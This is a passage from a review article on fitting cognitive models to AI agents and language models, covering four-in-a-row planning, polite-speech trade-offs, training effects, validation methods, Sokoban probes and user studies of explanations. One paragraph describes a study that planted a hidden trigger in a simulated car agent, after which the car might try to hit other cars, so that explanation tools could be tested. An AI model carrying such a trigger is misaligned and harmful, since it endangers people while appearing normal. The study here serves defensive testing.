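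The features came from a model of people and might be inaccurate for positions deep in a language model's tree, so the researchers repeated the analysis with features that assume nothing about which patterns matter. They counted how many of the board's four-square lines held each possible combination of the two players' pieces, such as two of one's own and one of the opponent's. The myopic model again fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models. The fitted γ was zero for ten of them, but 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The researchers describe these weights as small, but in the example above, 0.44 is enough to reverse the preferred move.

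The way language models write may also put the full-tree model at a disadvantage. If a language model examines replies mainly for the move it already favours, working backwards from those replies can lower that move's value while the other candidates keep their immediate values. The full-tree model would then predict that the language model will reject the move it examined most carefully.

### Removing paragraphs from the reasoning

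An experiment on three of the language models avoids this problem because it does not depend on scoring positions. The researchers deleted selected paragraphs from a trace, gave the edited trace back to the model that wrote it, and recorded whether the model chose a different move.

| Paragraphs deleted | Moves that changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | between 0.0% and 2.1% |
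| The final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and the chosen branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that discuss only candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that discuss only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, since deleting the chosen branch often changed the move. Restoring only the paragraphs about candidate moves brought the original move back almost every time, and also restoring the opponent's replies made little further difference.

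However, this doesn't show that the deeper search had no influence. A paragraph that discusses only the candidate move may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, which the model reached after going through the replies. With that verdict in the trace, the model can choose a move without the analysis behind it. A stricter test would cut the trace just before the verdict, either keep or remove the deeper analysis, and let the model write the rest. In the experiment, the model could write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text), so it could do little more than state a move.

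Language models' search depth is also hard to compare with people's. The average maximum depth in the traces ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, depending on the model, while fitted estimates for people are typically 4 to 6. But a written trace is more like players' own reports, which give lower figures than the fitted estimates. A language model may also compute something about later moves without writing it down.

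Across the language models, considering more candidate moves predicted a higher win rate. Looking further ahead did not, after the researchers controlled for the number of candidates. However, there were only 14 models, and those that considered more moves also tended to look further ahead, so the analysis could easily have missed a benefit from depth. GPT-OSS-120B provides a cleaner comparison of amounts of reasoning because it had the same weights at both levels of effort. At the higher level, it wrote larger trees and won more often.

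### A cognitive model of polite speech

A cognitive model can also describe how a speaker balances competing goals. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. Someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, then chooses among eight descriptions, such as "good" or "not amazing". The value of saying u when the true rating is s is

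U(u) = ω_inf · ln P(s | u) + ω_soc · E(stars | u) + ω_pre · ln P(φ | u)

The first term rewards a description that lets the listener infer the true rating. The second rewards one that makes the listener expect a high rating, which is pleasant to hear. The third concerns how the speaker wants to appear, with φ ranging from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The weights ω add up to 1, and a softmax function turns the values into probabilities.

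For example, suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener is 90% sure of one star and expects 1.1 stars on average. After "not amazing", the listener gives one star a probability of only 30% and expects 2.2. If we leave out the third term, the speaker's choice depends on the other two weights:

| ω_inf | ω_soc | Value of "terrible" | Value of "not amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
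| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In the original study, people's fitted φ was 0.49 when they were instructed to be informative, 0.37 when instructed to be kind and 0.36 when instructed to be both. The weight on the impression they gave, ω_pre, was 0.62, 0.44 and 0.54 respectively.

Murthy and colleagues gave the same instructions to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The instructions changed φ in the same direction as in people, but much more strongly. The exact weights are harder to compare because the human study used a scale of 0 to 3 hearts and slightly penalized speakers for the extra word in "not amazing", while Murthy and colleagues used one to five stars and no such penalty. A wider scale makes the second term vary more, so the same ω_soc has a larger effect.

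Without any instructions, φ was about 0.2 higher in models that reasoned before answering than in those that did not. Reasoning could explain this difference, but so could other differences in training, because the comparison was between different models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) made a better-controlled comparison by varying the amount of reasoning within the same model. On a four-armed bandit with changing payoffs, the language models showed much less directed exploration than people, even with more reasoning.

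### How the weights move during training

Murthy and colleagues tracked the weights while training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model in four separate runs, one for each combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises following instructions and telling the truth, and HH-RLHF emphasises being helpful and harmless. In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes answers and a separate reward model scores them. In DPO, the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without writing new ones. The researchers fitted the polite-speech model at regular points in each of the eight runs.

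The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher ω_inf and HH-RLHF led to a higher ω_soc, as expected from their contents. But Qwen kept a higher ω_inf and a lower ω_pre than Llama in all conditions. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model may matter more than the preference data or the training method.

The results for φ fit this conclusion less well. φ ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs, whichever model the researchers started from. With DPO, it rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed more balanced for Llama. For this parameter, reward training seems to have removed much of the difference between the starting models. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which might explain why they converged. That reward model was also trained on parts of both preference sets, which may have made the sets' effects look more alike.

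These runs can show how the weights change during preference training, but not what the models learned from human text. Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned them again on the preferred answers before PPO or DPO. The difference between Qwen and Llama could come from pretraining or from this earlier post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining).

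### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Early evidence suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models behave more like people. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments and summarised their behaviour with ten measures, including learning rate, directed exploration and use of model-based planning. Models trained with human feedback were on average 11.7% closer to people than the others. But the two groups also differed in size and training data, so the feedback may not explain the difference. GPT-4, for example, was tested only in a version trained with human feedback.

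Later studies compared each model with its own pretrained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used records of 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, including bandits and the two-step task. They measured how much probability each language model gave to people's actual responses. Post-trained versions nearly always predicted these responses worse than the pretrained versions. The average difference was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

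*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reports a similar result for 10,050 human decisions in games such as bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several rounds, the pretrained version predicted people better than the post-trained version in 9.7 comparisons for every one in which it did worse.

These results do not directly contradict CogBench, which measured how models behave rather than how well they predict people. They also cover post-training as a whole, so they cannot isolate the effect of reward. Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on human choices to create Centaur made it better at predicting people in experiments outside its training data.

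To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to save a copy of the language model just before reward training and fit the same cognitive model to that copy and to the trained version. They could also train another copy for the same amount of time with the rewards shuffled among the answers. If φ changed in the same way in this copy, the change could not be due to which answers were rewarded. To test the effect of pretraining, they could use the design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same fine-tuning data to different pretrained models and checks whether a bias depends on the data or the pretrained model.

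The same comparison could show whether reward training makes language models myopic in four-in-a-row. If γ is already zero before reward training, the training did not cause the myopia, though it may have failed to correct it. However, before reward training, a model may write too little about future moves for researchers to extract enough trees, as happened with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

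## When does a good fit explain the agent?

A researcher who has fitted a cognitive model to an agent can make three claims about the model. The table lists the evidence each claim needs and illustrates each one with the gridworld agent that baits a predator.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the agent's choices. | The agent will wait on its next move. | The model correctly predicts choices that the researcher did not use for fitting. |
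| The model summarises the agent's strategy in human terms. | The agent stops two steps from the predator, waits for it to advance, then slips past. | The model behaves like the agent when it plays alone, the data can tell its parameters and its rivals apart, and its predictions hold when the game changes. |
| The model describes the computation inside the network. | The network works out the distance to the predator and waits when it equals two. | Activity in the network tracks this distance, and altering that activity changes when the agent waits. |

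*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) similarly distinguishes descriptive models, which summarise behaviour without necessarily explaining it, from mechanistic models, which tie behaviour to the brain. The guide is for psychologists, but its checks work equally well on agents.

### Predicting choices and playing alone

To test prediction, the researcher scores the model on choices left out of the fitting. In a game, setting aside whole episodes is safest, because neighbouring moves within an episode are often nearly identical. Without this test, a model with one parameter for every recorded choice would look perfect even though it could not predict new choices.

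When there is too little data to set any aside, researchers often penalise complexity instead. The Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T

where L is the probability the fitted model gives to all the choices together, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. With 300 choices, an extra parameter must raise ln L by more than ln(300)/2 = 2.85 to be worth including. That is an increase of about 1% in the average probability of each choice.

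A good score does not show that the model is right. Wilson and Collins simulated two learners in a task with three pictures and three buttons. One learner saw the pictures, while the other could not see them and learned only which button gave the most reward overall. The researchers then fitted a model of a learner who sees the pictures to both learners' choices. This was the wrong model for the blind learner, but it gave higher probabilities to that learner's choices than to the other's because the blind learner chose more consistently. The accuracy of the gridworld models, by itself, does not show that they are right either.

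The next check is to let the fitted model play by itself and analyse its behaviour in the same way as the player's. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, where the model receives the player's real history before each prediction. Suppose the better of two options changes from time to time, and a player follows by switching about once every 20 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 95% of the time. Playing alone, it would never follow a change, because its choices don't depend on rewards. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation by Palminteri and colleagues in which a model of this kind fitted a reward learner's choices better than a model that responded to rewards.

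A model can also fail by performing better than the agent it is meant to explain. In the picture task, one button is correct for two of the three pictures, so if the pictures are equally common, the blind learner cannot be right more than two-thirds of the time in the long run. The model that sees the pictures was fitted to the blind learner, but it outperformed that learner when it played alone with the fitted parameters. This revealed a mistake in the model that the prediction score had not shown.

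### Can the choices determine the parameters?

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, the researcher should check that the fitting procedure can estimate it accurately. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates players with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. If the two correlate weakly, or if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the program may contain an error or the task may provide too little information.

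Parameter recovery can succeed for some players and fail for others. Wilson and Collins simulated a delta-rule learner making 1,000 choices between two slot machines and recovered the consistency parameter β well only when it was between about 1 and 10. Choices are almost random when β is very low, and when it is very high the player nearly always picks the higher-valued option, so raising β further changes almost nothing. The learning rate was also harder to recover outside this range. A comparison between people and agents therefore needs simulated players that resemble both groups. The simulated players in the restless-bandit study resembled only the people.

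Sometimes even unlimited data cannot determine a parameter. With two options, the softmax rule chooses the better one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · ΔV))

where ΔV is the difference between their values. If β is 4 and ΔV is 0.25, their product is 1 and P is 0.73. If β is 2 and ΔV is 0.5, the product is still 1 and P is still 0.73.

Suppose a person and an agent play the same two machines, one of which pays 25 points more than the other, and both pick the better machine 73% of the time. The agent's training program converts 100 points to a reward of 1, so the agent's ΔV is 0.25. The person may care twice as much about 25 points, which would make their ΔV 0.5, but a researcher cannot tell this from their choices. A researcher who assumes that ΔV is 0.25 for both will estimate β as 4 for both, although on the person's own scale β would be 2. Researchers therefore cannot use β to rank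 two players by how consistently they choose if the players' reward scales may differ. Parameter recovery will not detect this problem, because the simulated players have the reward scale the researcher assumed.

Some parameters avoid this difficulty if the two scales differ only by a constant factor. In the choice rule for the restless bandit, doubling the scale doubles both the expected payoffs and the uncertainties, which halves β and doubles the perseveration bonus ρ but leaves the exploration parameter φ unchanged. The difference in φ between people and networks is therefore easier to interpret than the differences in β and ρ.

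Recovery also cannot detect a mechanism that the model leaves out. Suppose a player has a β of 5, the two options differ in value by 0.4, and the player acts as if the left option were worth an extra 0.2. The player chooses correctly 95% of the time when the left option is better and 73% of the time when the right one is, or 84% on average. A model without the side bias matches this average with a β of only 4.2, so the player's consistent preference looks like extra noise. When Wilson and Collins fitted models to simulated players of this kind, including the bias greatly improved the estimates of both β and the learning rate.

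Hidden perseveration distorted estimates of exploration in the same way. Researchers disagree about a similar problem with confirmation bias. Godara (2026) argues in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri* that a learning rate that changes over time can look like a bias towards confirming evidence. A person who learns quickly at first and then more slowly tends to keep early preferences. A model with constant learning rates may reproduce this by giving too little weight to results that contradict those preferences.

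### Can the data tell the models apart?

In model recovery, the researcher simulates players from every candidate model, fits all the candidates to each player, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated that player. Wilson and Collins tried this with five models, ranging from random choice to a learner with both values and habits. The comparison always selected the random-choice model for random players, but it selected the most complex model for only 30% of the players that model had generated. When the simulated players chose less randomly, the models were much easier to tell apart.

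We can also use these counts to judge how far to trust a winning model. Suppose all five models were equally likely to begin with. When the random model fits a player best, there is only a 54% chance that the player is really random, because noisy learners can look random. The chance is 97% that a player best fit by the most complex model really uses it.

Differences in noise could mislead a researcher who compares people with agents. Suppose both use the same complex strategy, but people choose more erratically. A simpler model may score better for the people and the complex one for the agents. The researcher would then report that they use different strategies, when only the noise in their choices differs.

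*How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) passed both recovery checks convincingly. True and recovered values correlated at 0.948 for the learning rate and 0.996 for another parameter, and the model comparison identified the correct model for every simulated dataset. Such results show that the method works on players who follow one of the candidate models, but not whether a real person or agent follows any of them.

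### Does the model still work when the task changes?

A stronger test is to keep the fitted parameters fixed, change the environment, and check whether the model still predicts the agent's behavior. For example, an agent might be trained in a corridor where the goal is always at the right-hand end. In one model the agent heads for the goal, and in another it always goes right. Both models predict every move in the original corridor. If the researcher moves the goal to the left-hand end, the models predict opposite moves, and only one can be right. The correct model may be the one that predicts the agent will miss the goal, because an explanation of the agent has to cover its mistakes too.

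Parameters often do not transfer even between similar tasks. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, reviewed the evidence in humans and found that average learning rates in similar groups of adults ranged from 0.05 to 0.7, depending on the task and the model. They conclude that reinforcement learning models are models of behaviour, not of cognition. A learning rate can reflect slow learning from reward in one task and working memory in another.

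In one example, 187 participants learned which response went with each picture. A standard model showed no relationship between age and learning rate in blocks with three pictures, but learning rates rose with age in blocks with five. A model that included working memory resolved the contradiction. With three pictures, participants learned mostly by holding the answers in working memory, whose capacity did not change with age in this group. With five, they relied more on gradual learning from reward, which did change with age.

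In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested the idea directly by giving the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, three tasks in one session.

| Task | Feedback | Average learning rate after good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Match four butterflies to two flowers | Correct choices pay 70% of the time | 0.22 |
| Find the box with the coin | The right box pays 75% of the time and switches without warning | 0.77 |
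| Match two to five pictures to three buttons | Always accurate | 0.07 |

Learning rates varied more between tasks than between people within a task. The high rate for the boxes makes sense because a player has to react quickly when the coin moves. The rate in the last task is low partly because the model included a separate working memory, so its learning rate covers only the learning that working memory does not explain.

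To check whether poor fitting had caused the disagreement, the researchers simulated players with the same parameters in all three tasks. The method detected the agreement between tasks in these players, but the agreement was usually significantly weaker in people. How randomly a person chose was most consistent across tasks, but only when the tasks were similar enough.

Later studies mostly support this picture. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) gave five tasks to 548 people. Nearly all the parameters passed the recovery check, and most were at least fairly stable when 115 people returned two weeks later. But parameters with similar names in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The exceptions were β and its equivalents, and even their strongest correlation was 0.345, which means about 12% shared variation.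 The evidence on learning rates is weaker because only two tasks had one, and one of those tasks gave unreliable results.

Exploration may transfer better. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) reports that several bandit tasks can measure a common tendency to explore, but scores from single tasks were not very stable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of directed exploration over six weeks was 0.513 on a restless bandit and 0.300 on a task that varies how many choices remain.

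Parameters can even change when the same people repeat the same task. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and another three days later. Deep RL agents have often practised for millions of steps before a researcher fits a model to them, so a difference between an agent and people in their first hour on a task may come from how much each has practised. Researchers could test this by fitting the model to the agent at several stages of training and to people over several sessions.

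### Cues outside the feature vocabulary

If the agent responds to a cue that the modeller left out of the model's features, the model may attribute the agent's behaviour to a feature that tends to occur with that cue.

Suppose an agent waits whenever a warning light is on and ignores the predator. The modeller records the predator's distance but not the light. In the recorded games, the light was on in 90% of the situations where the predator was near and in 10% of those where it was far away. A model that predicts waiting when the predator is near will be right 90% of the time. It will do equally well on held-out games, because the light and the predator's distance are correlated there too. Yet its predictions depend entirely on distance, which has no effect on the agent.

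If the researcher switches the light on and off at random, the model's accuracy will drop to 50%. This shows that the model is wrong, but not what it lacks. The researcher could also train two large networks to predict the agent's choices, one from everything the agent receives as input and the other from the named features alone. If the first does much better, the named features probably leave out a cue.

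The problem is more serious in some tasks than in others. In the gridworld, the eight distances and angles determine where everything is on the board, so the vocabulary omits nothing visible. But a StarCraft II screen contains far more than a short list of features can cover. The 2018 beacon study looked for a human concept that the agent might lack, but an agent may equally have a concept that the modeller has no name for.

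### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A good fit to behaviour shows only that the agent could have used the model's algorithm. As Eckstein and colleagues point out in their 2021 review, infinitely many other algorithms would fit equally well. To support a claim about how the agent computes its choices, researchers have to find the model's variables inside the network and change them.

Bush and colleagues report such an investigation in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. The agent has no built-in model of the game, but it solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps before starting. This suggests that it uses the extra time to plan, but learned rules of thumb might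 also produce the improvement, so behaviour alone could not show whether the agent plans.

The researchers guessed that a planning agent might represent two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these values from the network's activity. Each probe received only the network's 32 numbers for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead, so they were not just computing the values from the board's layout.

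The plan also improved with more computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. In some puzzles, the probes showed the network building a route, then replacing it with a longer one when the first was blocked.

A probe may still find information that the network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore used the probes' signals for "never" and for direction to steer the agent onto a longer route, as described earlier. They did this in 200 puzzles where the agent could take a longer route and 200 where it could push a box along one. For comparison, they added random signals of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

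| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, signals from the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random signals | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, signals from the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random signals | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random signals, which served as a control, sent the agent along the longer path in about 30% of puzzles, so a detour alone would not show that the researchers had found the plan. The signals from the probes caused the detour much more often.

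This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them. The evidence for how it searches was weaker, because it came mainly from examples in which routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights of another Sokoban network with the same type of design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and they identified 59 that store planned paths. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%.

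They also found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, which leaves room for another route. This account led to a successful prediction in a new environment. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

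A cognitive model that searches only forwards, like the one for four-in-a-row, might predict many of this agent's moves and still misdescribe its search. But looking inside the network does not remove the vocabulary problem. Bush and colleagues could probe only for concepts they had thought of, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The network's design also helped both groups, because each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board. Many agents have no such layout.

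Researchers could apply the same method to a fitted cognitive model. If a Kalman filter describes how a bandit-playing network explores, some signal in the network's activity should track the uncertainty about each option. Increasing that signal for one option, without changing its expected payoff, should make the network more likely to choose it. If changing the signal has no effect, or a random change has the same effect, the Kalman filter may still summarise the network's choices, but it does not describe how the network makes them.

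### When a summary is enough

A behavioural model can be useful even if it doesn't describe the agent's mechanism. Someone who shares a workspace with a robot needs to know when it will stop, and a rule that reliably predicts this is useful whether or not the robot's network contains the rule. A behavioural model is also much shorter than a description of the 96 channels in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, and researchers can fit one without access to the network's weights. It may be the only practical way to compare a person with an agent, since nobody can inspect a person's brain the way Taufeeque and colleagues inspected their network.

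*Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented* (Liefooghe and van Maanen, 2023) discusses how much psychology a program needs when it models its user. A simple flashcard program that repeats the cards a learner gets wrong often works without a theory of memory. But it cannot tell whether the learner has forgotten a word and needs more practice, or is tired and needs a break. Liefooghe and van Maanen therefore favour models that represent the mental process, but they insist that researchers validate each parameter separately before treating it as a feature of cognition.

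The same distinction applies to agents. If an agent waits because of a light that always appears with the predator, a model that attributes the waiting to the predator will still correctly warn a user when the agent will wait. But it will mislead an engineer who tries to change the agent's behaviour by altering how the agent perceives the predator, and its warnings will stop being correct when the agent moves to a building where the lights work differently. Researchers who offer a behavioural model as a summary should therefore state the range of situations in which they tested it, and test it again whenever the agent's training or surroundings change.

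## Do the explanations help people predict an agent?

An accurate summary of an agent doesn't help people who misread it. Researchers have to run experiments with users to find out whether people read explanations correctly, and the results depend on which tasks they give those users.

### What counts as help

The most direct test is to ask people what the agent will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Language models wrote some of the explanations, so participants also had to say whether they had spotted any hallucinations (plausible but false statements). Participants always saw the explanation before their second attempt, so practice or a second look at the scene could account for part of any improvement.

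A prediction test also has to be given without showing users the answer. The StarCraft II display that Somers and colleagues built shows the agent's predicted action beside the saliences, so a user could score well just by reading the action off the screen. To find out whether the user has learned anything about the agent, a researcher would have to remove the display and ask about a new scene.

Another measure is whether people can find out why an agent fails. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. Participants had to identify which features of the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), the researchers planted a fault in a simulated car, which drove normally until a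 trigger event and then might, for example, try to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight using a tool for querying the agent's behaviour and five using a ready-made selection of highlights. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the fault, but groups this small can reveal only a very large difference. If seven of the eight students with the tool and two of the five with the highlights had found the trigger, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the tool's favour about 12% of the time.

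Trust is harder to score. The hypothesis in the world-models study was that explanations would increase trust in the agent, but more trust may be a mistake when an agent is failing. A better goal is trust calibration, which *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) defines as the process by which people adjust their expectations of a machine's reliability. Researchers need both good and bad agents to measure it. Participants in the user studies for *xSRL* (2024) watched videos of an agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack after a safety patch. They answered questions about the agents, including whether the agents would reach the goal safely.

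People can correctly predict how well an agent will do without understanding how it chooses its actions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes an agent that follows the directions on signs but ignores the distances. An observer can still use the distances to predict how well the agent will do.

The cognitive-architecture papers of 2018 to 2020 report no controlled user tests. Somers and colleagues called their 2019 displays prototypes and said the work was at an early phase. The displays were meant for cases such as a drone that circled a hiker many times before dropping its package. A user could rewind to the moment when the flight became odd and see which features were influencing the drone, but the researchers did not test whether users would draw the right conclusion. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and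 Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 papers and listed the lack of user studies among the field's main limitations.

### How people read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that without an explanation, people expect an AI to decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose map looks most similar.

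The theory expresses this as Bayes' rule. If c is a possible answer and e is the map the person sees, then

P(c | e) = P(e | c) · P(c) / Σ P(e | c′) · P(c′)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. P(c) is what the person would expect without a map. P(e | c) falls as the map becomes less like the one the person would draw for c:

P(e | c) = λ · e^(−λ(1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 when the two maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions and 0 when they have no area in common. The constant λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against an answer.

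In one trial, participants had to guess whether the AI had labelled an image "toaster" or "quill". Suppose a person starts out 70% sure of "toaster". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map the person would draw for "toaster" and 0.7 to the one for "quill", and λ is 5. The likelihoods are e^(−4) = 0.018 for "toaster" and e^(−1.5) = 0.223 for "quill", leaving out the factor λ, which cancels. The probability of "quill" rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.223 / (0.3 × 0.223 + 0.7 × 0.018) = 84%.

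Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels, one of them correct, and chose the one they thought the classifier had given. A control group of 41 saw only the image, and another 46 people also saw a saliency map. To learn what maps people would draw themselves, the researchers asked separate groups of 65 and 72 people to outline the areas they considered important for the correct and incorrect labels.

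The control group expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, but it was right on only about a third of the images. The theory predicts this overestimate, because people find such images easy. The maps raised the accuracy of predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right, although the drop could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 8 points on average but fell for 33 of the 89 images.

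That average depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If the same two effects held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the maps would lower accuracy by 1.3 points (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3). People would notice more of the rare errors, but they would also wrongly suspect errors in some of the many correct answers.

Across images, the theory's predicted accuracy correlated with participants' actual accuracy at 0.86. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and a high correlation was likely even if the maps had little effect. People who expect the AI to be right will usually predict it correctly when it is right and incorrectly when it is wrong, so their starting expectations already explain many of the differences between images. In a more informative comparison, which the researchers had planned, the full theory predicted responses to images it had not been fitted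 to better than the starting expectations alone did, reducing the mean squared error by 0.014. It also did better than a version that compared maps pixel by pixel, but only by 0.005.

### From single images to a series of actions

The idea that people start from what they would do themselves probably applies to agents too. Someone who would walk around the green beacon in StarCraft II is likely to expect the agent to do the same, so they need an explanation most when the green beacon blocks the way to the orange one.

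The display for these scenes could strengthen users' mistaken expectation that the agent will go around the green beacon, if they read it as Yang and colleagues' participants read saliency maps. It gives "blocking" a fairly large negative bar for the decision to select orange, and blocking is also the reason a person would give for going around. The display also shows the predicted action, which would correct users in that scene, but they might still expect the agent to go around in the next one. Researchers could test this by showing the saliences with and without the predicted action.

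The theory's treatment of expectations would also need to change. Yang and colleagues used the control group's average response as everyone's starting expectation, which is reasonable when nearly everyone sees the same object in a picture. In a game, two good players may prefer different moves, so the starting expectation has to come from the individual user. The user's expectation also changes as they watch the agent, and the theory has no term for this.

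An action may also make sense only as part of a series. Wells and Bednarz point out that explanations of reinforcement learning usually have to cover several related actions, such as three moves that together avoid a later penalty. In the predator game, the saliences for the waiting step show that the predator's distance matters, but a user who hasn't thought of the baiting trick may still not see why the agent has stopped.

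### Drones and other user studies

The Carnegie Mellon group's drone work was connected to a larger project, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation). Somers and colleagues trained their drone agent in a simplified version of COGLE's flight simulator. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE's own user study, in which people had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for delivering supplies in the mountains.

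The project produced three types of explanation. "What" explanations compared the two drones' actions on a mission. "Why" explanations described each drone's abilities, which the researchers worked out by changing the conditions and seeing how the drone responded. "Where" explanations marked risks on a map.

Explanations given after the decision had only a small effect on people's ability to pick the better drone for themselves. This shows that people may learn little even from explanations in plain language and pictures, though it was not a direct test of cognitive salience, because the explanations took other forms. The task was also difficult. The risks depended on the combination of terrain, flight decisions and mission goals, so an explanation of one mission may not apply to the next.

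After seeing the small effect, Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful as advice before the decision. Because they reached this view after seeing the results, it needs to be tested in a separate experiment. It also changes what counts as success, because a user who chooses well with an explanation on the screen has a good decision aid but may be no better at supervising a drone without it.

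Ferguson (2021) reports a similar weakness in research on systems that answer questions about images. Simple explanations helped people estimate how competent a system was, but only slightly improved their predictions of whether it would succeed on a particular example. Someone might learn that a system is right 70% of the time and still not know which answers to check.

A later study of reinforcement learning, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), had a more positive result. Participants answered prediction questions about groups of agents, including when a task would happen in a search-and-rescue scene with four agents and four tasks. The new explanations described how agents depended on one another and which conditions were uncertain, while the baseline explanations described agents separately. Participants answered more questions correctly with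 the new explanations and rated them more highly. This comparison doesn't show how much either kind helped relative to no explanation, and the baseline may have confused people.

### Explaining only what will surprise the user

If an explanation helps mainly when the user expects the wrong thing, a system could save its explanations for those moments. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe the purpose of an explanation as resolving differences between a system's model and the user's understanding of it. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, recommend explaining unexpected behaviour in advance, so that the user doesn't mistake it for a fault and lose trust. Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2020) suggest predicting when the user will expect the wrong thing by comparing a model of the user with a model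 of the agent.

A model of people in general may miss what surprises a particular user. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called model tracing to fit an instance-based model to one person. After each decision, the person's choice and its outcome replace the model's own in memory, so the next prediction draws on that person's experience. The paper applies the method to a rescue game in Minecraft, where players decide whether to treat victims as they find them or start with the critical ones, who die sooner.

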